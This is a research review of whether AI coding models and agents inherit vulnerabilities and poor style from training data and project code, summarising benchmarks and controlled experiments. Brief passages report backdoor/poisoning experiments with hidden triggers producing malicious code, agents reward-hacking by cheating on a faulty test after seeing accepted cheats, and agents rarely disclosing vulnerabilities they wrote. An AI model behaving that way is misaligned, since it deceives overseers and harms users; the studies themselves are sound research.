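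Fine-tuning is also a poor substitute for pretraining. It comes last, and in this experiment it used the same kind of task as the test, writing a function from a description. Both facts probably gave each training example more influence than it would have had among trillions of pretraining tokens. However, the clean copy had already been pretrained on uncleaned public code, which may have kept its fault rate up. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

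Semgrep both selected the training functions and graded the output, so the measured fault rate could fall further than the true one. Suppose that Semgrep flagged a query built with plus signs but missed the same vulnerability written with one of Python's other ways of inserting text. Filtering would remove the first version from the training set and leave the second. The model might then learn to write the second version, which Semgrep would pass as clean.

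Two of the researchers inspected 400 of Semgrep's warnings and judged 97.75 per cent of them to be correct. This shows that false alarms had little effect on the result, but the check did not measure how many faults Semgrep missed. He et al. cite a manual check of another detector, part of the CyberSecEval security benchmark, in which 96 per cent of warnings were correct but the detector missed 21 per cent of the insecure patterns its rules were meant to cover. Grading the output with a second analyser, or by trying to attack the programs, would have made the result more convincing.

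### Other experiments with cleaned or faulty data

Xue and colleagues ran a similar experiment with code smells and larger models. They did not delete the smelly functions but had a language model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, rewrite them. This removed 91.6 per cent of the smells that SonarQube had found. In a trial on 50 projects with working tests, 91.3 per cent of the rewrites kept the code's behaviour intact. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the cleaned ones, and asked each for 1,000 functions:

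| Model | Smells, no fine-tuning | Smells, original data | Smells, cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 152 | 159 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 137 | 167 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 126 | 154 | 26 |

All three models produced fewer code smells after training on cleaned code and more after training on the original code. Most of the smells were bad names, which matter less than tangled logic. Excluding bad names, the totals still fell from 75 to 23, from 43 to 18 and from 55 to 11 with cleaned instead of original data. Functions too complicated to follow easily became much rarer in only one model, falling from 35 to 11. In the other two, they fell from 5 to 4 and from 10 to 6, which could be chance.

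This is good evidence that maintainability depends on training data, and it covers models from two developers. One weakness, shared with the work of Improta and colleagues, is that SonarQube both guided the cleaning and graded the results. Another is that a capable model partly wrote the cleaned functions, so the smaller models may have improved by imitating its style as well as by no longer training on code smells. Deleting the smelly functions instead of rewriting them would have ruled out this imitation.

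Xia and Alalfi tried to show the same thing for security, but their evidence is weak. They trained one copy of CodeT5, an older and much smaller type of model, on all the functions in their CodeSearchNet sample, and another on only those that passed Bandit's checks. They tested both with five requests for code prone to vulnerabilities, such as code to run a shell command or check whether a user exists in a database. They submitted each request three times, but each model gave the same answer every time, so they had only five outputs per model to compare.

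Most of these outputs were unusable. When asked for a function to run a shell command, one copy repeated the same two lines 54 times and never ran a command. Only the database request produced code a programmer could repair. The copy trained on everything pasted the username into the query, while the copy trained on filtered code used placeholders. This is the predicted difference, and in the same kind of query as the earlier example, but it is only one pair of outputs. Even the version with placeholders was broken, repeating the same condition over and over. Xia and Alalfi call the results "weak but supporting evidence".

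Other researchers have done the opposite and deliberately added faulty examples to the training data. In general, the more vulnerable functions they include, the more vulnerabilities the model writes. This dose-response pattern is strong evidence that the faulty examples cause the vulnerabilities. However, some of these experiments simulate an attacker trying to poison the data, and they use small, artificial training sets. They show that models can learn a vulnerability from examples, but not how much models learn from faults scattered thinly through an ordinary corpus.

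### Evidence closer to pretraining

Pretraining a model twice, once on ordinary code and once on cleaned code, is expensive. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) came closer than most to this comparison by resuming the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each run used about 50 billion tokens, 16 per cent of them code. Only the Python code differed between runs, so the researchers could measure the effect of each cleaning step.

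"Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code" started with about 41 million Python files from The Stack v2. Nearly 10 per cent did not compile under Python 3.10, and a model trained on the remaining files scored higher. The paper then removed every file that scored below 7 out of 10 in PyLint, with an extra penalty for excessive comments. This cut the collection by another third and raised the HumanEval score by a little more than one point.

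Rewriting the remaining files helped much more. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, first rewrote them to follow a style guide, which added 7 to 9 points. It then made each file self-contained and its algorithms more efficient, for another 5 to 6 points.

Filtering helped only a little, which suggests that badly written files did only modest harm to the model's ability to write working programs. The larger gains from rewriting are harder to interpret because the 70-billion-parameter model that tidied the code also added its own knowledge. Fujii and colleagues avoided models near the frontier, reasoning that extra data improves those only marginally. The gains for the strongest current models could therefore be smaller.

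The experiment shows that the quality of pretraining code affects the correctness of generated code. Its main limitation for the question of inheritance is that it did not test whether that quality also affects security or maintainability, because the researchers judged the generated code only with HumanEval and a version of it with more tests.

### Which links have the best support

He and colleagues, in their review of 114 papers, sorted the reported links between training data and generated code into 12 groups. Six of them concern a fault in training code that leads to a similar fault in the output:

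| Fault in the training code | Papers | Main evidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, incomplete or obsolete code | 14 | Controlled removal of code that does not compile; outdated calls counted in public code and in output |
| Vulnerabilities | 10 | Audits, comparisons of outputs and deliberately planted flaws |
| Inefficient code | 4 | Training that rewards fast solutions over slow ones; a planted inefficient design |
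| Missing checks and error handling | 2 | Removal of empty error handlers, combined with other cleaning |
| Unclear code | 2 | Fine-tuning on simplified functions, with people rating the output |
| Poor structure | 1 | The researchers' own interpretation |

Links between faults in training data and faults in generated code are easiest to trace for syntax errors and outdated library calls, because a program can detect the same fault in both. He et al. caution that the number of papers on a link measures how much attention it has received, not how strong it is. Of the 101 links they recorded, 61 concerned correctness and only six concerned robustness, maintainability or ease of understanding.

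Some of the ten papers show that a corpus contains vulnerable code, and others show that a model writes it. One study found that GitHub Copilot reproduced the vulnerable version of a piece of code more often than the repaired version. In another, researchers trained a model on examples with a hidden trigger, and the model wrote malicious code whenever the trigger appeared. This experiment proves that training data can cause a model to write malicious code in a deliberate attack. The Copilot result is closer to ordinary use, but it does not isolate the training data as the cause.

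Maintainability has the weakest support in the review. The only paper in that row measured smells in generated code and proposed public training code as the explanation, but did not test it. The wider evidence is stronger. Improta and colleagues recorded a 71 per cent fall in maintainability issues after cleaning the training data, and all three models in the experiment by Xue and colleagues produced code with fewer smells. But both results concern faults within single functions, so they don't show whether a model trained on projects that divide large programs badly, or copy the same logic into several files, learns to do the same.

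Models may also inherit good habits. One of the two papers on missing checks compared generated programs with human solutions to the same tasks and found that the generated code handled unexpected input at least as well in 94.2 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that the models had learned from their training data to check inputs, but they did not test this explanation either.

The review also shows that models can produce poor code without having learned from poor examples. The largest group of links, with 22 papers, concerns material that is missing or scarce in the training data. In one study of changes to libraries for the programming language Rust, models solved 56.1 per cent of tasks when the changes predated their training cutoff and 32.5 per cent when they came later. The training data contained little or nothing about the later changes, and removing faulty code from it would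 not have filled that gap.

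## How often do current models and agents write poor or insecure code?

In October 2026, the two best models in a long-running test wrote secure code for 73 per cent of short exercises in which it is easy to introduce a vulnerability. On larger tasks in real projects, the best agents wrote working, secure code between 25 and 37 per cent of the time, depending on the test. Researchers chose tasks on which a mistake was likely, so these figures don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is secure. Far fewer people have measured maintainability, but the evidence so far suggests that the code is bloated and increasingly complicated.

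### Short exercises

The first well-known measurement, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), tested GitHub Copilot on 89 short programming tasks covering 18 types of weakness. About 40 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, according to the summary in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python tasks with a newer Copilot, and the vulnerable share fell from about 37 to 27 per cent.

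Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has published a series of similar tests since 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the method. The model gets 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. In each task, the model writes a function from a comment that describes it but does not mention security. The model can write the function securely or insecurely, and Veracode's static analyser checks the result for the weakness being tested.

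The four weaknesses are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, a website puts one user's text into a page without neutralising it, so a script hidden in the text runs in other people's browsers. In log injection, a program copies a user's text unfiltered into its log, which lets an attacker forge entries.

| Share of tasks with secure code | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
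|---|---|---|---|
| Headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

The average in the first report, from 2025, was also 55 per cent. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68 per cent, while more than half of the models scored between 50 and 53 per cent. In October, Veracode announced the first meaningful gain since the series began, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73 per cent.

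The gain is harder to interpret than the announcement suggests. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that the 18 models' scores average 62 per cent, as reported, but the scores for the four weaknesses average only 50. The two averages should match if each weakness accounts for 20 of the 80 tasks. The July figures also differ, with a headline of 56 per cent and an average of 49 across the four weaknesses. Perhaps the breakdowns include additional, older models, but Veracode does not explain the difference.

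Vonk also points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from the choice of models. Veracode's figure of 68 per cent for the previous high is also in doubt, because its spring update lists scores of 70 to 72 per cent for GPT-5 models in October 2025 when they reasoned at length. Compared with those scores, the best score has risen by one to three points in a year.

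In its spring update, Veracode attributes the failures to public code. It argues that training data contains thousands of queries with input pasted into them and far fewer with placeholders, and that models reproduce the more common pattern. This does not fit Veracode's own results very well, because the models avoided SQL injection in more than 80 per cent of tasks. Either later training made the models favour placeholders, or safe queries were more common in the training data than Veracode supposes.

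The explanation is more plausible for Java, where Veracode points to legacy code. In the spring, 29 per cent of Java tasks produced secure code, compared with 57 to 62 per cent in the other three languages, and many models did badly in Java even on SQL injection. By October the Java figure was still only 31 per cent.

### Agents in real projects

An agent working on a whole project has more opportunities to make mistakes than a model finishing one function, but it can also read the surrounding code and test its own work. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. The agent fills in missing functions in the smallest task, writes whole files in the next, and rebuilds a substantial part of the project in the largest. The original code for these tasks averaged about 155, 1,800 and 4,100 lines, respectively.

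The instructions describe what the code must do and never mention security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the program works, and another attacks it while it is running.

Five of the six agents passed the functional tests on about 90 per cent of tasks, and the sixth on 74 per cent. Claude Fable 5 most often wrote code that was both functional and secure, on 25.1 per cent of tasks, and the others did so on 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. For 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the agents wrote a working and secure solution. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested. Qwen3.8-Max also drafted the instructions and helped rewrite the tests, but it ranked in the middle, so it does not seem to have benefited.

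An agent can be thorough and still leave a vulnerability. In one attempt, Kimi-K3 had to write a Java service that imports archives of files in YAML, a common text format for data. It wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, built 33 checks of its own, and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3 had used the YAML library's default loader, which creates any kind of Java object specified in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe loader and passed all the tests.

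Results varied a great deal with the type of vulnerability:

| Type of vulnerability | What the code has to do | Working and secure, all six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Check that data fits the space reserved for it | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Stop a file name from pointing outside its folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | Keep a user's input separate from commands | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | Refuse to create arbitrary objects from a file | 19.0% |
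| Access control | Check who is allowed to do something | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Reject unacceptable input | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch addresses that users should not reach | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Leave private data out of a response | 0.7% |

The last two rows cover only 15 of the 150 vulnerabilities, but the agents almost always failed on them. The six agents made 144 attempts at the information exposure tasks, and only one succeeded. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well". Careful programmers check the length of an array in any application, so a model can learn to do the same from good public code. But which data a response may reveal depends on the application and its users, so a model can't decide this by following a general coding habit.

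The researchers also had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each model, and found evidence that some models inherited vulnerabilities directly from their training data. GPT-5.6-Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 reproduced the original code word for word more often than any other model. The remaining models failed in other ways. For example, Kimi-K3 left out any defence the instructions did not spell out, and Qwen3.8-Max often wrote programs that froze or ran far too slowly. Cleaner training data might reduce the vulnerabilities that models recall from memory, but it would not obviously make an agent consider a risk nobody had mentioned.

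*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, by Zhao and colleagues, introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from Python projects in which programmers wrote a vulnerable feature and later repaired it. The researchers restored each project to its state before the repair, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it. The project's existing tests check whether the feature works, and the tests that accompanied the repair check whether it is secure. In the conference version of the paper, which has 186 tasks, the best agent used Claude 4 Sonnet and wrote working code for 57 per cent of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8 per cent.

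That model is now old, and later ones do better. The security company Endor Labs reruns the SusVibes tasks as new models come out. Its *Is AI coding safe?* (2026) reported a best rate of 17.3 per cent in March, for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6, working through the code editor Cursor, wrote working code for 84.4 per cent of tasks but secure code for only 7.8 per cent. By September the best rate had more than doubled, as Compagna (2026) reported in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*:

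| Model, in Claude Code | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, counting recalled solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 41.3% |

The table includes the last column because the repaired versions of these projects are public too. Endor Labs looks for signs that a model remembered the published repair instead of working out its own, and removes those solutions from the score. Opus 5 would have come first if those solutions had counted. Models reproduced these repairs through the same kind of memory that led them to reproduce old vulnerabilities in the study by Wu and colleagues. Endor Labs has kept refining how it detects recall, so its March and September figures are not strictly comparable.

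Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of working code that was secure: 33 per cent for Fable 5, 44 per cent for Opus 5 and 43 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 in the second column only because more of its code works.

Compagna also describes a kind of success that agents almost never achieved in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The task involved Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. Anyone on the network had once been able to read its error log. Before writing any code, Fable 5.1 examined how the project served files and found that the obvious method would bypass the login check. It then built a version that required a login. No other agent on the Endor Labs leaderboard solved this task.

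Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, ran a third set of tests on four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He used SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short pieces of code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the models solved 83 to 95 per cent of tasks, up from 44 to 61 per cent for an earlier generation. Only 24 to 36 per cent of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested for. In one of the tests, the model that most often wrote working code also had the worst security.

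Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, paid for the study but left the design and conclusions to The Weather Report. In Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security*, the same 24 to 36 per cent is a share of working code, not of all answers. If so, the rate for all answers would be a few points lower, which would not change the conclusion.

### Fifteen applications without SQL injection

Agents did better on some of the same vulnerabilities in a test by the security company Tenzai. Tenzai asked five agents to each build the same three web applications from scratch. SecurityWeek names the agents as Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. The instructions specified the features and the technology to use but included no general security advice. Tenzai searched the 15 applications for vulnerabilities with static analysers and AI agents that tried to break in, and people confirmed every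 finding.

They found 70 vulnerabilities, or between four and five per application, according to the AppSec Day Israel (2026) summary, though SecurityWeek counts 69. None was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. The agents consistently used parameterised queries, so all of them would have written the order search correctly.

The agents did much worse at controlling what each user was allowed to do. They could enforce simple permissions but struggled with more complicated rules, even though the instructions described them in detail. They also made mistakes in business logic, meaning the rules for how a service should work, when the instructions left out a detail. Above all, they almost never attempted protections that nobody had asked for, such as a limit on login attempts.

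For web applications like these, then, the textbook example of an inherited vulnerability is no longer typical. The gaps Tenzai found look more like those in the bottom half of Wu and colleagues' table, where the defence depends on a decision about the particular application.

### Why the results differ so much

Failure rates are much higher in these benchmarks than they would be in everyday work, mainly because of how researchers choose the tasks. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that a programmer once got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities whose repair touched many files and lines in a large project. These choices make sense for a test, since easy tasks would reveal little. None of the benchmarks measures how common such risky tasks are, but suppose that they make up one in 20 of an agent's tasks and that the agent introduces a vulnerability in three out of four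 of them. It would then do so in just under 4 per cent of all its tasks, which is far below 75 per cent but still amounts to 37 or 38 vulnerabilities in a thousand tasks.

The surrounding code also matters, and it probably explains most of the difference between Veracode's and Tenzai's results on cross-site scripting. The models Veracode tested wrote secure code in only 18 per cent of the cross-site scripting tasks, while Tenzai found no exploitable case in 15 applications. The agents Tenzai tested often failed to clean the user's input, but they displayed it through modern web frameworks, which neutralise scripts automatically. A short function in an exercise may have no such framework around it, and the same failure would matter in any project without that protection.

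The definition of insecure code also varies between tests. Veracode's static analyser flags suspicious code whether or not anyone could attack it. SusVibes and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues run the program, which gives better evidence of a real vulnerability. But their tests mainly check for the flaw that the original programmer left, so an agent could avoid that flaw, introduce another and still pass.

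A static analyser, by contrast, checks for many patterns at once but misses errors of logic and authorisation. The security company DryRun, which sells an alternative to such tools, found many of these errors in agents' code, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*.

Security tests can also be too strict. Endor Labs found that a few SusVibes tasks require implementation details that an agent would be very unlikely to guess, and it excludes them from its scores. The original SusVibes results may therefore slightly understate agents' performance.

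Finally, some researchers mention security in the request and others do not. Wu and colleagues reran four agents with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's functional-and-secure rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, and two other agents gained 16 or 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. In Kabanov's study, a similar instruction added one to eight points on the tasks set in real projects. Endor Labs always asks agents to follow good security practice, so its 37.4 per cent for Fable 5.1 does not measure what the model does by default.

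### Are people any better?

The benchmarks cannot show whether agents write safer code than human programmers. Human programmers originally wrote a vulnerable version of every SusVibes feature, so their score on the benchmark is zero by design. An agent that gets 37 per cent right is not necessarily safer than a programmer, because the benchmark leaves out the features that programmers got right the first time.

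In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan took C and C++ code in which a programmer had introduced a vulnerability, cut it off just before that point, and let Copilot continue. Copilot wrote the same vulnerability about 33 per cent of the time, the later fix about 25 per cent of the time, and something else in the remaining cases. The researchers concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, since it often avoided a mistake that a person had made.

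This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a second programmer given the same unfinished code would also have avoided many of the first one's mistakes, and the code that matched neither version could have contained different vulnerabilities. The experiment does show that Copilot was more likely to repeat the old flaw than to write the fix, which is relevant to inheritance whether or not Copilot does better than people.

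A more recent benchmark, SecureVibeBench, is also based on human mistakes. Its 105 tasks come from vulnerabilities recorded by OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds open-source programs unexpected inputs to make them fail. The best of five agents wrote correct and secure code for 23.8 per cent of the tasks, according to NameOcean's *The Reality Check Week*. This result is close to the 25.1 per cent in the tests by Wu and colleagues, and it has the same limitation when used to compare agents with people.

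A fair comparison would give programmers and agents the same new tasks and instructions, and grade their work the same way. The result would depend on which programmers took part. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which people with less than a year's experience were much more likely to be enthusiastic about leaving the coding to an agent. For a beginner, the alternative to an agent's code may be their own first attempt or no program at all, whereas a bank would want to know how the agent compares with its own engineers.

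The amount of code matters as well as the error rate. An agent that introduces as many vulnerabilities per line as a person, but writes twice as many lines for the same feature, will introduce twice as many vulnerabilities.

### Code that is hard to maintain

Maintainability is harder to study because a benchmark ends when the tests pass, while the problems caused by bad structure appear months later. The best evidence comes from following real projects over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in about 800 open-source projects that had started using Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, with changes in similar projects without Cursor over the same period.

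Projects that adopted Cursor produced code much faster, but only temporarily. Static analysis warnings rose by about 30 per cent and a measure of code complexity by about 40 per cent, and both increases lasted. The researchers' analysis suggests that the extra warnings and complexity later slowed the projects down.

The comparison with similar projects makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count, but the projects chose when to adopt Cursor. A team might adopt it just as it starts adding many new features, which would make the code more complicated anyway. Some of the increase may also reflect larger projects, since an analyser has more to warn about when there is more code. The models behind Cursor have also improved a great deal since then.

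More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, an August 2026 post on the consultant John D. Cook's website, describes one developer's experience with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The developer found the code readable at first glance but often two to three times longer than necessary. In one session, the agent took half an hour to write a few hundred lines, and the developer then spent four hours getting it to shorten and simplify them.

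Several of the developer's other complaints are familiar code smells. The agent wrote similar helper functions in different files instead of reusing one, gave functions 10 to 20 separate inputs, and left unexplained numbers in the code. It didn't split up a file even when the file passed 10,000 lines. But GPT-5.6 produced a good structure when the developer pressed it on a hard design problem. The model could do better than its default, which resembles the gap between knowing a security rule and applying it.

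One person's account cannot show how common these faults are, and the post acknowledges that other languages, projects and instructions might give different results. It also does not show that the agent inherited the faults from its training data. A model could have learned to duplicate functions and leave numbers unexplained from public code, where both are common. Excessive length may have more to do with post-training, because a reward for passing tests does not penalise an agent for writing three times as much code as it needs.

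The developer also notes that no widely accepted benchmark measures code quality, though some measure whether solutions work. One attempt at a code-quality benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench from Snorkel AI (2026), reports two solve rates. The "basic" rate counts only whether the code behaves correctly, while the "tasteful" rate also considers bloat and how well the code fits the project's existing practices. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest basic solve rate, at 62.1 per cent.

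Poor structure can also make security worse. If an agent writes the order search query separately in three files and all three are vulnerable, a programmer who fixes one may never learn about the other two.

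## Do agents copy the faults of the code base they work in?

Agents copy faults from the code around them. In the first controlled study of this, five agents wrote secure code about 35 percentage points less often when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. Training teaches a model to continue text in keeping with what came before, so the files an agent reads influence what it writes. Even a model that writes secure code by default can therefore copy a vulnerability from the project it is working on.

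### Early experiments with faulty examples

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) measured this effect in OpenAI's Codex, the model behind the original GitHub Copilot. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes such as counting one step too far. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

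The researchers called this an alignment failure rather than incompetence. By their definition, a model is misaligned if it can tell what users want but gives them something worse than it could produce. Codex could do better, because it wrote better code after correct examples. The researchers only assumed that it could tell what users wanted, because a little fine-tuning would teach it to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the faulty examples had confused the model because they were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely, since such mistakes are common on GitHub.

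Larger models still solved more problems overall. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the widening gap as "unwanted imitation". As a model gets better at predicting text, it also gets better at predicting that one bug will follow another.

Later experiments showed that early models coped badly with faults already in the code. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested four small models on half-written functions. They solved 41 to 55 per cent of HumanEval problems when the opening was clean and 0.5 to 3 per cent when it contained a potential bug. In some cases the models wrote the same continuation for both openings. They were failing to work around an existing fault, which is not quite the same as adding a new one.

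Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, collected 16,899 single-statement mistakes that programmers had made in Java projects and later fixed. Given the code before each mistake, the largest Codex model wrote the original mistake 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. The other completions matched neither, and about 90 per cent of a sample of them were also wrong. The preceding code was the same in the buggy and fixed versions, so Codex was not copying a bug in front of it and had more likely learned these mistakes, or similar ones, in training.

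The study does show that the model was sensitive to its context. Adding a single comment describing the upcoming code made mistakes and fixes almost equal, at 5,329 and 5,149. A program had written these comments from the corrected code, so they may have revealed the correction. But comments written from the faulty code also reduced the ratio, from about two mistakes per fix to 1.6.

### Secure and insecure neighbours

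Current agents choose which files to read. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, tested whether this makes them copy vulnerabilities. The researchers gave agents identical tasks in copies of a project that differed only in how secure the related code was.

In 96 of the tasks, the agent had to build a small web service from a detailed specification. One such service stores text templates and fills in the blanks. The project already contained up to five finished services, which the new one did not need. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each finished service, and also ran every task without any of them. An attempt succeeded only if it passed all the functional tests and withstood all the attacks.

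Insecure neighbouring services reduced the success rate of three agents by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points, even though the request never mentioned them. The average difference between the two was therefore 7.8 points, and it reached 12.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The researchers also built 20 pairs of tasks from five established C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. They removed code where the project had once had a memory-safety vulnerability and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one task of each pair and less secure in the other. They checked the result by running the program on an input known to trigger the old vulnerability.

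All five agents succeeded less often when the similar code was insecure than when it was secure. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest gap, succeeding in 91 per cent of attempts with secure code nearby and 42 per cent with insecure code nearby.

One of the tasks came from OpenSC, which is software for smart cards. The agent had to build the path of a new file by adding the file's two-byte number to the path of its folder. In simplified form, the safe version looks like this:

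```c
if (path->len >= MAX_PATH - 2)
    return ERROR;
path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
```

The first two lines check that two more bytes will fit. The project already had a nearly identical routine for another type of card. In both versions of the project, GPT-5.6 Sol found that routine, remarked that it matched the request and copied it. The new code included the check only in the version where the existing routine did. That version handled the test input safely, while the other crashed.

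Agents seem to copy particular patterns like this one rather than general carelessness. When the researchers surrounded a task with services whose types of vulnerability did not apply to the new service, the effects were small and inconsistent. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers predicted a broader effect, in which Codex would complete confused code with more confused code. The ETH experiment does not rule this out for a project that is bad throughout, because the insecure services it used still worked correctly.

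The researchers asked three of the agents to explain the vulnerable C and C++ code they had written. In 76.5 per cent of cases, the agents said they had followed other code with a similar vulnerability. Models can be wrong about their own reasons, but these explanations are consistent with the controlled comparison. Although the agents could usually identify these vulnerabilities on review, they seldom mentioned them without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user for 11.8 per cent of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9 per cent, while the other three agents never did.

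Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code, or a general reminder about security, left gaps of 11 to 32 points. With the security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol always succeeded when the similar code was secure, but only 68 per cent of the time when it was not.

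### Why the effect was larger in C and C++

The 3.4-point figure compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code, whereas the 35.4-point figure compares insecure code with secure code. Comparing insecure with secure code in both cases gives 7.8 and 35.4 points. The C and C++ tasks have no neutral baseline, because an agent cannot do them without the surrounding project. The 35.4 points therefore combine the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones, in unknown proportions.

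The researchers attribute the remaining difference to agents relying more on existing code when the task requires it. The specification describes a web service completely, but to fill a gap in FFmpeg an agent has to read the surrounding code.

The design of the tests probably contributed too. The researchers chose gaps with similar code elsewhere in the project, so the agent could find a nearly complete answer to copy. They also scored each C or C++ task on a single vulnerability, the one that the similar code either prevented or allowed. A web service, by contrast, can fail for many reasons unrelated to the neighbouring code.

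How the researchers selected their cases shows roughly how often an agent would find such a template. They started with 804 past vulnerabilities, each fixed by changing one function. An automatic search found similar code elsewhere in the project for 253 of them, or 31 per cent. The true share is probably lower, because code that looks similar does not always do the same job. The gap of 35 points therefore applies to a situation that is fairly common but not typical. The study also did not compare agents with human programmers, who copy nearby code too.

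### When an agent should follow the project

Following the existing code is often right. If a project depends on an old release of a library, a deprecated call may be the only one that works, and a model that uses it would be correct. Existing code can also contain security information that is missing from the request. Claude Fable 5.1 protected the error log in Home Assistant because it had first studied how the project served files.

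Agents can also pay too little attention to existing code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), a study of agent-written pull requests, found that agents often ignore functions a project already has and write new ones that do the same thing. A security check inside a shared function protects only the code that calls that function, not code that calls a duplicate.

Following convention makes sense where consistency is useful in itself, as with names, file layout, choice of library and error reporting. Leaving out a length check has no such benefit, since nothing else in OpenSC depends on its absence. The agent could have added the check to its own code, left the other routine alone and told the user that the check was missing there.

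The choice is harder when other parts of a program depend on the insecure method. If an application stores passwords with an outdated hashing method, for example, a new login page that used only a stronger one would reject every existing user. The agent can use the weak method for now or propose changing the whole application, but it cannot fix the problem inside the function it was asked to write.

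### How faults could spread further

Once an agent has copied a vulnerability, the project contains one more example for the next agent to find. In the web tasks, when the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, five insecure neighbours did more harm than one. The researchers suggest that each copy could make the next more likely, but this is a conjecture because they did not follow a project through repeated changes.

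Agents can pick up deliberate cheating in a similar way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Among agents that could see their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted, while 4 per cent cheated after seeing only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Code already merged into a project has also, in a sense, been accepted, though copying an unnoticed vulnerability differs from knowingly breaking a rule.

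Faults can also spread from one project to others if developers train new models on agent-written code. How likely this is depends partly on how much public code AI now writes, which nobody has measured well. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of Python functions by US contributors on GitHub at the end of 2024. Attempts to identify AI-written code from the code itself can be badly wrong. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), detectors flagged 82 per cent of one project's code from 2021 as probably written by a language model, although hardly anyone programmed with one then.

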